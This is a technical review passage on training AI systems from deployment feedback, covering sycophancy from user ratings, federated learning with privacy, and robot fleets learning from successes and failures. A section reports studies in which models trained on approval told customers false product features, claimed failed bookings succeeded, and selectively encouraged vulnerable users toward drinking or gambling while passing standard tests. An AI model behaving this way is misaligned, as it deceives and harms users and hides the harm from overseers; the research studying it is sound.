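$$\text{approval now} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_y}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{benefit later} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

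Here U(s) is the value of the user's decision if the facts are s, b_y is what the user believes about the facts after reading answer y, and P gives the real probabilities. A model can raise approval just by making the user's beliefs more optimistic.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant and simulated customers. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed; otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average score fell below zero. In one example, the model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

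The following invented example uses the same scoring. A customer needs an 8K television. The listing for a $900 set doesn't give its resolution, and 30% of such sets are 8K. Another set costs $1,200 and is definitely 8K.

| | "Yes, the $900 set is 8K" | "The listing doesn't say, but the $1,200 set is 8K" |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate thumbs-up | 90% | 60% |
| Customers who buy the set | All | Half |
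| Average benefit later | −0.40 | +0.46 |

The confident answer has an average benefit of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.40. Customers who buy the $1,200 set score 1 if the cheaper set was unsuitable and 0.75 if it would have been suitable. Their average score is 0.925, or 0.46 across all customers, including the half who buy nothing.

If the model gives both answers equally often and the baseline is the average reward, immediate ratings give the confident answer an advantage of +0.15 and the honest one −0.15. Waiting for the benefit reverses the ranking, giving the confident answer −0.43 and the honest one +0.43.

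Sparse feedback can undo this correction. If the trainer adds the later benefit to the immediate rating but counts that benefit as 0 for customers who never report back, the confident answer still scores higher unless more than about 35% of customers report what happened.

A system can also change who rates it. Suppose 500 users like flattery and 500 dislike it, and they give flattering answers a thumbs-up 80% and 40% of the time, respectively. The average is 60%. If half of those who dislike flattery leave, the average rises to 67% although the model hasn't changed. A trainer who looks only at ratings from the remaining users would think the model had improved.

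### An early experiment with vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a model might go to win approval. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its best- and worst-rated conversations with users simulated by other language models. The four settings were therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

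Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but users could not see the error. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for drinking or gambling. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to give them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from a short profile at the start of each conversation, which might describe someone as easily influenced. The model still learned to target them when the profiles did not describe them as gullible, so it could use other cues.

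This kind of targeting is hard to notice. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original model.

Two safeguards gave disappointing results. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

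The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that would happen in a real product. The researchers designed the users' reactions and describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The models were small, although Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became more harmful.

### Evidence from real people

Experiments confirm that people can prefer answers that may harm their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also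 trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality.

Both groups talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves. The study measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologised. Still, it shows that a company could improve ratings and repeat use while making its users less willing to settle their conflicts.

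Ratings from a real product show a similar tension. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that might distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over personal judgements and decisions. These interactions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings also depended on whether users recognised the harm. Ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, but well below average when users had sent messages Claude drafted and then said they regretted it. This fits the idea that people give more accurate feedback once they see the consequences, but only if they understand what went wrong.

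The data cannot show that these users would have rated a better answer lower. The ratings also come only from people who chose to leave them, and each covers a whole conversation. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and a change in so few conversations would barely affect an average rating.

### Possible remedies

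One remedy is to combine users' ratings with other rewards. OpenAI was already doing this when its update went wrong, so combining rewards is not enough. Han and colleagues also included safety in the reward for Meta's chatbot, but safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering ones.

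AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. They chose these values because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

Trainers can also limit how hard they optimise. In the formula above, a smaller β produces a smaller shift. Meta adopted a similar limit after V12 exploited its reward model. But a limit also reduces what the model learns from good feedback. Shapira and colleagues instead derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. A trainer would still have to distinguish false beliefs from true ones, since agreeing with a true belief is not sycophancy.

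Later ratings address the cause more directly. Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what happened after each purchase, and showed the result to the simulated customer before asking for a rating. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and real benefit, and human participants in a study also did better with the resulting model. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant's claims cannot influence it. The evidence is strongest for choices like shopping, where it is easy to check whether a product has a feature. Later ratings may not help when a chatbot has convinced someone of a conspiracy theory, because that person may still rate the chatbot highly a year later.

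OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but its fuller account doesn't explain how it would measure this.

Finally, developers can test for sycophancy separately from the reward. People noticed Composer's needless questions by monitoring behaviour that its reward did not penalise, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that the company's measurements had missed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test of 3,298 messages that accounts for whether the user's claim deserves agreement. Its automatic grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

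The test also shows why developers should test models with the personal information they would receive once deployed. Across 14 models, adding a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

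## Pooling feedback across deployments without sharing the raw data

A small company that uses a support agent may see only a few reliable outcomes a month. The agent's maker could learn faster by combining these with outcomes from hundreds of other companies. A firm that owns all its robots can collect their raw data, but a software maker's customers often cannot or will not share their conversations and code. *Federated learning* trains a shared model while each customer keeps its own data. Its best-documented use is predicting the next word someone will type, on millions of phones, where feedback is plentiful and prompt.

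### How much other companies' outcomes are worth

Suppose K companies use the same agent and each observes n outcomes, such as whether a customer who was offered a phone call ended up satisfied. Let σ² be the variance of outcomes within a company and τ² the variance of the true satisfaction rates between companies. As an estimate of the rate at a typical company, the pooled average has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nK}$$

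If the probability of satisfaction is about 0.5, σ² is about 0.25. A τ² of 0.01 means that companies' true rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. With 100 companies and 5 outcomes each, the pooled average has a standard error of 2.4 points. A single company's estimate of its own rate from 5 outcomes has a standard error of 22 points. Collecting more outcomes per company shrinks only the σ² term, so with 100 companies the pooled average's standard error never falls below 1 point.

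A company cares about its own customers, though, and not about a typical company's. The best estimate of its own rate gives its own data a weight of

$$\frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

and the pooled average the rest. Here σ²/τ² is 25, so the company's own data deserve a weight of 17% at 5 outcomes and 80% at 100.

Suppose phone calls satisfy 50% of customers on average but 70% at one unusual company. With 5 outcomes from that company, the combined estimate averages 53%, so the agent will offer too few calls. Pooling still reduces the typical error slightly, to about 17 points from the 20 it would be using only the company's own data. With 100 outcomes, the company's own data would give a slightly smaller error than pooling (4.6 points against 5.4), but the company can't know beforehand that it is unusual.

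A live test at Microsoft shows this shift from shared to personal data. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) gave the SwiftKey keyboard a shared language model that did clearly better in offline tests, but the overall error rate barely changed over two weeks of real typing. SwiftKey also learns from each user separately, and this personal model soon outweighed the shared one. The gains appeared mainly among new users.

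Pooling reduces random error but not a bias that all the companies share, such as a tendency for satisfied customers to leave more ratings. It also doesn't make any single outcome arrive sooner. The formulas above concern a single number, whereas online learning changes a model's weights, and Patel's examples of it all have millions of users.

### One round of federated training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, *federated averaging*. The participants, called clients, can be phones or whole companies. Training proceeds in rounds:

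1. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of clients.
2. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. The client sends back its new weights, or just the change, and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the results and starts the next round.

The average is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where w with the superscript k is the set of weights from client k, n_k is the number of examples that client has, and n is the total. If one company has 900 outcomes and another has 100, the larger one gets 90% of the influence. The shared model therefore suits the average outcome, which may not be the average company.

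McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two neural networks gave a bad result when the networks had started from different random weights, but a much better network than either one when they had started from the same weights. Every round of training therefore begins from a shared model. Letting clients take many training steps between averages cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

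### Hiding each client's contribution

Even if the data stay on a phone, the model update the phone sends can reveal them. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update to a simple model based on word counts can show exactly which words someone typed.

*Secure aggregation* lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a basic version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two phones have updates of 3 and 5 and the secret number is 40. The server receives 43 and −35, from which it can recover only the sum of the updates, 8.

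Even the sum can expose someone, since a model may memorise an unusual phrase that only one person typed. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. A training procedure M satisfies it if

$$P[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two datasets X and X′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible trained models. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

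Google's keyboard, Gboard, achieves this in two steps, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. Each phone first *clips* its update Δ, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C. The server then adds random noise to the sum. In simplified form, the average over m phones is

$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

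where the noise has a standard deviation of zC in every direction. Google used at least 6,500 phones per round and set z to 7. The real method also coordinates the noise between rounds, which this formula leaves out.

### What Google has shown with real phones

Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty Gboard models in this way and tested them on users. They measured privacy loss with zCDP, which is related to ε and is also better when smaller. The table shows some of the next-word prediction results.

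| Model | Estimated phones | Privacy loss (zCDP) | Change in accuracy | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 1.86 | +7.8% | Based on word sequences |
| German, Germany | 3.24 million | 0.48 | +12.5% | Based on word sequences |
| English, India | 7.72 million | 1.14 | +0.4% | Neural network without differential privacy |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 0.45 | +0.3% | Neural network without differential privacy |

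The large gains in Europe came with a switch to a neural network, so they can't be attributed to learning from users alone. The results for India and Brazil are more informative because the old and new models were both neural networks. They show that strong limits on each phone's influence need not make predictions worse.

Small populations get weaker protection because the server has to use the same phones more often. A phone in Portugal could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds, while one in Brazil took part at most three times in 3,600.

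The formal guarantees are also weaker than they may sound. For seven models that rank candidate words, ε was between 5.1 and 9.6. At 5.1, including a person's data could make some result up to about 170 times as likely. This is a worst-case limit, and the actual leakage may be much smaller.

Reaching all the phones is another difficulty. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that a Japanese model trained for 38 days used only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available at some point. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but couldn't finish it. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be chosen, so people with certain habits were overrepresented in the data.

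Google's newer system moves the training off the phones. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it to secure server hardware, which can decrypt it only for programs that Google has published in advance. For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. An English model trained this way had a third of the current model's privacy loss and took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users changed were about the same for both models.

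The largest of these models that Google has trained on the new system has 10 million weights, about one three-thousandth as many as Meituan's support model. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how such small models can still help train a larger one. A large model writes artificial phone conversations, and small models trained privately on real typing help to score how realistic those conversations are. Google then gives the realistic ones more weight when it trains the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. A maker of support agents could similarly use a small, privately trained model to choose training conversations for a large one.

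A keyboard gets feedback immediately and almost every time, because the next word someone types is the correct answer. Gboard is strong evidence that federated training works at scale, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn from a complaint that arrives a month later.

### When few clients have anything to report

Privacy noise is designed to hide anything that only a few people contribute, which includes rare feedback. Suppose 6,500 phones take part in a round and 1% of them have a new outcome. If all 65 push the weights in the same direction by the clipping limit C, their sum is 65C, well above the noise of 7C. If only one phone in a thousand has seen a particular fault, the sum is about 6.5C, which is below the noise. More rounds would help, since the signal accumulates faster than the noise, but every round adds to the privacy loss.

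If the server invited only phones with a new outcome, and 1% of phones had one, it would need 650,000 available phones to fill a single round, which is most of the estimated population in Portugal.

Noise is a bigger problem when the clients are companies. Suppose the same 500 companies take part in all 1,000 rounds. With independent noise in every round, the total zCDP is 1,000/(2z²), so keeping it at 1 requires a z of about 22. The largest possible signal is about 22 times the noise, compared with more than 900 times for Gboard. Protecting each customer instead of each company would need less noise, but the shared model might then reveal a company's practices, such as how readily it gives refunds.

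When outcomes arrive late, a client may finish its update after the shared model has changed several times. According to Daly and colleagues, Meta's Papaya system lets phones send updates independently and weights them when it adds them to the model, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest phone. However, an update computed from an old model may no longer improve the current one.

Delay causes a different problem in Google's newer system, because its decryption keys expire. Daly and colleagues give the example of a 30-day limit covering both collection and training. If a coding agent uploaded a record on the day it wrote some code, the record could become unreadable before anyone learned whether the code had survived. The client would have to keep the record until the outcome arrived, then upload both together.

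The number of examples is also a poor guide to how much a client can teach. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-GRPO*, adapt GRPO to federated training and weight each client by the spread of its rewards:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A client whose attempts nearly always succeed gets little weight, however many examples it has, because its outcomes have a small spread. *FGRPO* (2026) instead gives more weight to clients that make consistent progress relative to the difficulty of their tasks.

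Fed-GRPO came close to centralised training on mathematics problems. It sent 32 times less data with no loss, because over 96% of the weights did not change during a client's local training. But a program checked the answers to these problems, so the spread in rewards reflected the model's successes and failures. In food delivery, much of the spread comes from slow couriers, so weighting companies by it could give the most influence to those with the noisiest ratings.

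### Learning preferences that conflict

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *FedRLHF*, extended federated learning to human preferences. Each client k adds its own users' feedback H to the ordinary reward:

$$R_k(s,a) = R_k^0(s,a) + \lambda H_k(s,a)$$

where λ sets the weight of the feedback. The client trains on this reward, and the server averages the updates. In a test with ten users from a film-rating dataset, the average accuracy of predicting whether someone would like a film rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds. But the correlation between the predictions and an individual's tastes ranged from 0.06 to 0.61, so the shared training served some users far better than others.

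A single computer simulated all the clients, and rules or another model generated the feedback. Fan and colleagues kept raw feedback away from the server but did not add differential privacy.

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that a model averaged over clients who want opposite things can be a good starting point for training one for each client. They simulated 40 clients in four equal groups, which differed in whether they preferred simple or advanced answers and humorous or serious ones. The federated reward model chose the preferred answer 50% of the time, no better than chance, but 93% of the time after ten training steps on a client's own data. A model trained on everyone's data in one place reached only 52%.

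According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because every client has to learn to detect humour, even though they disagree about whether it is good. Averaging keeps this shared ability and cancels the opposing preferences, so a client needs little data to learn whether to favour or avoid humour. Companies with strict refund policies and companies with generous ones might benefit in the same way, if each then adjusted the model to its own policy.

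The benefit took longer to appear when one group was larger. With 30 clients who preferred simple answers and 10 who preferred advanced ones, accuracy stayed at 62% after ten local steps. Choosing clients equally from each group raised it to 92%, and doubling the length of ordinary federated training raised it to 91%. A company with unusual needs therefore has reason to care about how often the server includes similar clients, as well as how much data it has.

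Kim and colleagues also used recorded judgements from 34 real people who had compared summaries. For three small language models, federated training followed by local training was 4 to 10 points more accurate than local training alone. Balancing the groups added only 1 or 2 points, which could be due to chance because each person had just 50 test comparisons. The data were not sparse, since each person had given more than 4,000 judgements on average.

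### Shared models with local adapters

A client can keep its adjustments separate from the shared model by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. The usual kind, LoRA, replaces a large table of weights W with

$$W + BA$$

where B and A are much smaller tables. In an example from Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, W has 589,824 weights, while B and A together have 12,288. The server averages W across clients, and each client keeps its adapter to itself.

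This is a natural way to combine common and local knowledge, because the shared weights can learn how to handle a complaint while the adapter learns one company's preferences. But the adapter still has only that company's data to learn from. By the earlier formula, a company with five outcomes should rely on them for only 17% of its estimate, and an adapter trained hard on five ratings would give them far more influence. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which each client has data on too small a share of people's preferences to infer what its own user wants.

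The evidence for adapters is still thin. Jiang and Sarkar simulated five clients with 120 pairs of answers each. Adapters made training converge more fully but left accuracy about the same, and the researchers measured accuracy on the same pairs they used for training.

Other recent experiments with federated language models are also small. *FedLoVA* (2026) used three clients, and *CF-LoRA* (2026) divided existing datasets among twelve. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) notes that many studies of training on private data avoid real phones. Dividing a finished dataset tests how well averaging works when clients' data differ, but it cannot test the effect of late outcomes because every answer is already known when training starts.

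### Dishonest participants

Anyone who contributes to a shared model can try to corrupt it. Suppose 99 companies send an update of +0.1 for some weight and a dishonest one sends −20. The dishonest update changes the average from +0.10 to −0.10. Clipping every update to between −0.2 and +0.2 restores the average to almost +0.10. Fan and colleagues mention another defence, using the median instead of the average.

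A median would also exclude the updates from ten honest companies with unusual needs, because it treats a rare preference the same way as an attack. It is hard to combine with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates a server would need to compare.

Sparse feedback makes attacks easier. If only 65 phones in a round have an honest outcome to report, 66 fake accounts can outvote them without exceeding the clipping limit. Secure hardware can prove that a client ran the right program, but not that a rating was sincere. Customers who learned that complaints led to larger refunds could train the agent to be more generous by complaining.

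### Contracts that forbid training

Guo and colleagues list hospitals, financial firms and companies with private code among those that cannot pool their data, for reasons of privacy, ownership or regulation. Federated learning avoids copying the data but still trains on it. A contract that only forbids moving data off a customer's servers might therefore allow federated learning, but one that forbids using the data to improve the supplier's models would presumably rule it out, even with encryption and added noise, because the model updates are still derived from the data.

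Some customers may accept a private adapter or stored notes that improve only their own agent. Others might agree to shared training if they could check what happens to their data. Google's newer system ties each upload to a public list of permitted programs, and a supplier could do something similar to show that it was following its contract.

Customers who refuse shared training also affect the model everyone else gets. If online shops agree to it and banks do not, the pooled average reflects shops, and a bank that starts using the agent will have to correct the model with the few outcomes it has of its own.

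## Robot fleets that learn from shared successes and failures

A company that owns all its robots can copy every recording to one server, so it does not need federated learning. Anyone watching can also see within minutes whether a robot has packed a box correctly. Robot fleets are therefore good for testing how much a shared policy can learn from yes-or-no outcomes. Two experiments in 2026 tested this with robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot.

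### One policy on sixteen robots

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to control 16 two-armed robots using camera images and a written instruction. Four of its eight tasks involved restocking groceries on shelves, in a freezer and in a cooler. The other four, making tea, fruit juice and cocktails and packing shoes, usually took three to five minutes each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise.

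Training began with 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were human demonstrations, and the rest were earlier attempts by robots and sessions in which people explored ways to fail. The robots then worked for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, while a central computer trained the policy on an equal mix of old and new data. In one long run, a new recording typically became available for training within 41 seconds, and an updated policy typically reached the robots within 38 seconds. People took over when a robot needed correcting, and their actions were added to the training data.

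### How one reward reaches the early steps

The policy plans about one second of movement at a time, in blocks of 30 actions. A five-minute task therefore has some 300 blocks and a single reward at the end. Temporal-difference learning carries the reward backwards. A critic estimates the value of each block, which is roughly the chance that the attempt will succeed, and training moves this estimate towards

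$$y = r + \gamma^{30}\,\mathrm{Quantile}_\tau\big(V(s')\big)$$

Here r is any reward during the block, s′ is the situation one second later and γ is 0.9999. V(s′) is the distribution of values that the critic gives to the actions recorded in situations like s′. A fraction τ of those actions have values at or below the quantile, so a high τ makes the quantile reflect the better actions.

Suppose the recordings contain ten ways of dealing with a jammed juicer lid. Eight succeed 10% of the time and two succeed 90% of the time. A robot that has learned one of the two good actions should succeed 90% of the time, which is the value the quantile gives when τ is above 0.8. A critic that used the average would value a jammed lid at only 26% and mark down every step that led to one.

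Wang and colleagues lower τ when the distribution is spread out, because high estimates are then less trustworthy. They start from 0.9 while the robots are working and from 0.6 in the earlier training on recordings, where τ averaged 0.52. At 0.52 the quantile is close to the median, and in the juicer example the median is 10%, which is lower than the average. Their argument about rare successes therefore applies mainly to the stage when the robots are working.

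Replacing the distribution with a single number, an average weighted towards better actions, lowered the final score on the long tasks from 0.91 to 0.78. It also lowered the score after the first stage, from 0.79 to 0.72, so the distribution probably helps in some other way too. In the first stage, the critic for long tasks looked ten blocks ahead instead of one, so a reward could travel back through 300 blocks in about 30 jumps.

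### What the 95% means

The table compares the final policy with the alternatives. HG-DAgger trains the policy to imitate both successful attempts and people's corrections. RECAP uses a value function to label actions as better or worse than expected, then trains the policy to produce the better ones.

| Method | New robot-hours | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | None | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
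| HG-DAgger | About 60 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | About 120 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while deploying, first stage only | None | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while deploying, both stages | About 60 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues call the 0.95 an average success rate of 95%, but it combines two kinds of score. Grocery tasks were scored as either successes or failures. On the long tasks, graders gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points, with 0.5 for a step that had a small flaw or needed one retry. An attempt that failed one of six steps could still score 0.83, so the 0.91 does not mean that 91% of the drinks and shoeboxes turned out right.

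The gain on long tasks is still large, and extra data alone does not explain it, because HG-DAgger had about as many new robot-hours and RECAP had twice as many. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of trials, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Using failures to choose what to imitate

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used up to 96 robots and no critic. They call their approach Collective Experience Learning. Each of five tasks had its own policy, which demonstrations and human corrections had already brought to an average success rate of 81.0%. From then on, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Training worked as follows:

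1. The system stores recent successful attempts from all the robots.
2. When an attempt fails, it takes about three seconds of the recording from just before the end.
3. It compares them with every stored success, using the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and picks the ten closest matches.
4. It adds a second on either side of each match and makes training use these stretches more often.
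5. The policy learns to imitate the successful actions, and the robots receive the new version.

Each stretch of successful movement i has a priority w, which sets how often training uses it. After each failure the priority becomes

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + \text{overlap}_i$$

where the overlap is the share of the stretch that lies inside a match. A new stretch starts at 0.5. One failure raises a fully matching stretch to 1.44 and lowers the others to 0.44, so training uses the match about three times as often. If a robot knocks the lid off a phone box, training therefore concentrates on moments when other attempts placed the lid correctly.

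Imitating only successes may seem crude, but it is closely related to the policy gradient. With a reward z of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no baseline, the gradient of the success rate J is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[z \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = J\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \,\Big|\, z = 1\right]$$

Failures contribute nothing to the gradient because their reward is zero. The gradient therefore points in the direction that makes successful actions more probable, provided the successes came from the current policy.

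Yu and colleagues also analyse an idealised task whose steps succeed or fail independently. In this task, the benefit of imitating a success at one step is proportional to the square of that step's failure rate, so practising a step that fails 20% of the time helps four times as much as practising one that fails 10% of the time. This is a good reason to choose what to practise based on failures, as long as the search finds the right step.

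On the phone-packing task with 16 robots, training with the search raised success from 79.2% to 86.7%, while training on all successes equally lowered it to 64.2%. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each match lowered success to 57.5%. Sending the robots a new policy every 100 updates instead of every 500 reduced success from 86.7% to 75.0%, so fresher data did not always help. These results come from a single task, and the method appears to need careful tuning.

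### Blaming an action or practising a step

Wang and colleagues lower the estimated value of actions that led to failure, so the policy learns to avoid them. Yu and colleagues never train on the failed actions and use failures only to identify where more practice is needed. Somebody's robot must already have succeeded at that point.

Looking at the last few seconds works when mistakes quickly end the attempt. In the stool-assembly task, dropping a screw counted as an immediate failure, and in most tasks, eight seconds without progress did too. But the coding agent in the earlier example made its mistake at step 18 and learned of the rejection at step 50, so a search based on its last actions would find successful examples of opening a pull request. A good critic could trace the failure to step 18, although real critics often miss such mistakes.

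Yu and colleagues compared their method with two that use value estimates, but the data were very different. For phone packing, their 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a day and reached a 98.3% success rate. RECAP used 458 new attempts and 978 from the earlier training, and reached 75.0%. RLT, which trains small adjustments to the policy on one robot, reached 85.0% after about 40 attempts with frequent human corrections. Without corrections, 16 robots reached a similar 86.7%, probably after well over a thousand attempts. Neither of these last two results is clearly above the starting 79.2%, but the comparison fits the earlier evidence that a robot learns far more from a correction than from being told whether it succeeded.

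A fairer comparison comes from a simulation study by ETH Zurich and other institutions. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, had a general-purpose policy pick up household objects in simulated homes, where it initially succeeded about 30% of the time. They compared three ways of learning from the results:

- The policy imitated its own successful attempts.
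- The policy stayed fixed, and a critic chose the best of 32 actions it proposed.
- The policy itself learned to produce actions that the critic valued highly.

When robots practised several tasks together, those that used a critic to choose among proposed actions succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points more often than those trained by imitation. Those whose policy was trained with the critic succeeded 43 to 50 points more often than imitation. Outside the training set, the critic-based methods raised success by up to 58 points for familiar objects in new scenes and up to 39 points for new objects. These gains depended on varied practice, since training on a single task made the policy worse with other objects. On another benchmark, whose tasks had little in common, practice on as many as 64 tasks did not improve performance on new ones.

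This is strong evidence for critics over plain imitation, at least in simulation. The imitation method did not search for matching successes, so the result does not test that search. Korniak and colleagues also found that critics predicting a distribution of returns performed poorly on several tasks at once. This seems to conflict with the 16-robot experiment, but the two methods differ. Wang and colleagues' critic predicts one number for each action, and their distribution describes how these numbers vary between actions.

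### More robots or more data

Yu and colleagues tested every policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 120 trials per task. The table shows success rates in per cent by the number of robots used in training. The rates for the largest fleet used for each task range from 93.3% to 99.2%.

| Task | Start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
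| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Connecting a phone charger | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

With the smallest fleets, every policy ended up worse than it started. Larger fleets raised success on all five tasks, although the last increase, from 64 to 96 robots, added only four successes in 120 trials, which could be chance.

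The experiment does not show whether the extra robots mattered or only the extra data. Each robot worked for the same time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much data as 16. The memory for recent successes also grew with the fleet, by about three hours of recordings for every four robots. To separate the two effects, 16 robots would have to work for about 41 hours each, matching the 660 robot-hours of the largest run, and use the same amount of memory as that run.

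Some evidence suggests that variety among robots matters. Even robots of the same model differ in calibration and wear. In the largest run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts while others failed in most of theirs. During the earlier training on human corrections, data from one robot lowered success at assembling a stool from 63.3% to 1.7%, while data from four robots raised it to 80.0%. The policy trained on one robot's data may have learned the peculiarities of one workstation and one operator. But four robots also supplied more data than one, so the comparison is only suggestive. *SOP* (2026), which describes the system that Wang and colleagues built on, reports that performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots, which could also reflect variety, volume or both.

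*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that few robot studies vary the amount and the variety of data independently. Korniak and colleagues come close in their simulation study, which compared practice on one object in eight scenes with the same number of attempts on eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scenes gave 6.6 points more success in new scenes, and varying the objects gave 9.4 points more success with new objects. *EgoVerse* (2026) similarly found that, once there was a moderate amount of first-person video of people, adding new scenes helped more than filming longer in the old ones, although the test did not measure robots' success. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes a test, in simulation and on real robots, that would fix the total number of samples and vary the number of contributors, environments and objects.

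If the benefit of pooling comes from variety, pooling data from 96 robots packing the same phone in one building would help less than pooling data from 96 robots in different warehouses. The evidence for pooling would then be stronger than the results by fleet size suggest, but the gains would depend on where the robots work as well as how many there are.

### Favourable conditions

Both experiments avoided most of the problems that make customer feedback difficult. A robot packing phones finished an attempt about every four minutes, and a person then marked it as a success or failure using written rules, so recording the outcome didn't depend on a customer replying. Everyone also wanted the same thing, a closed box with the right contents.

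People also restored the scene after each attempt, which took a lot of labour but let the robots practise the same task all day. Outside the lunch break, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time on average, partly because some were waiting for a reset. The system did not make faster robots wait for slower ones. Yu and colleagues estimate that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if each update had required one attempt from every robot.

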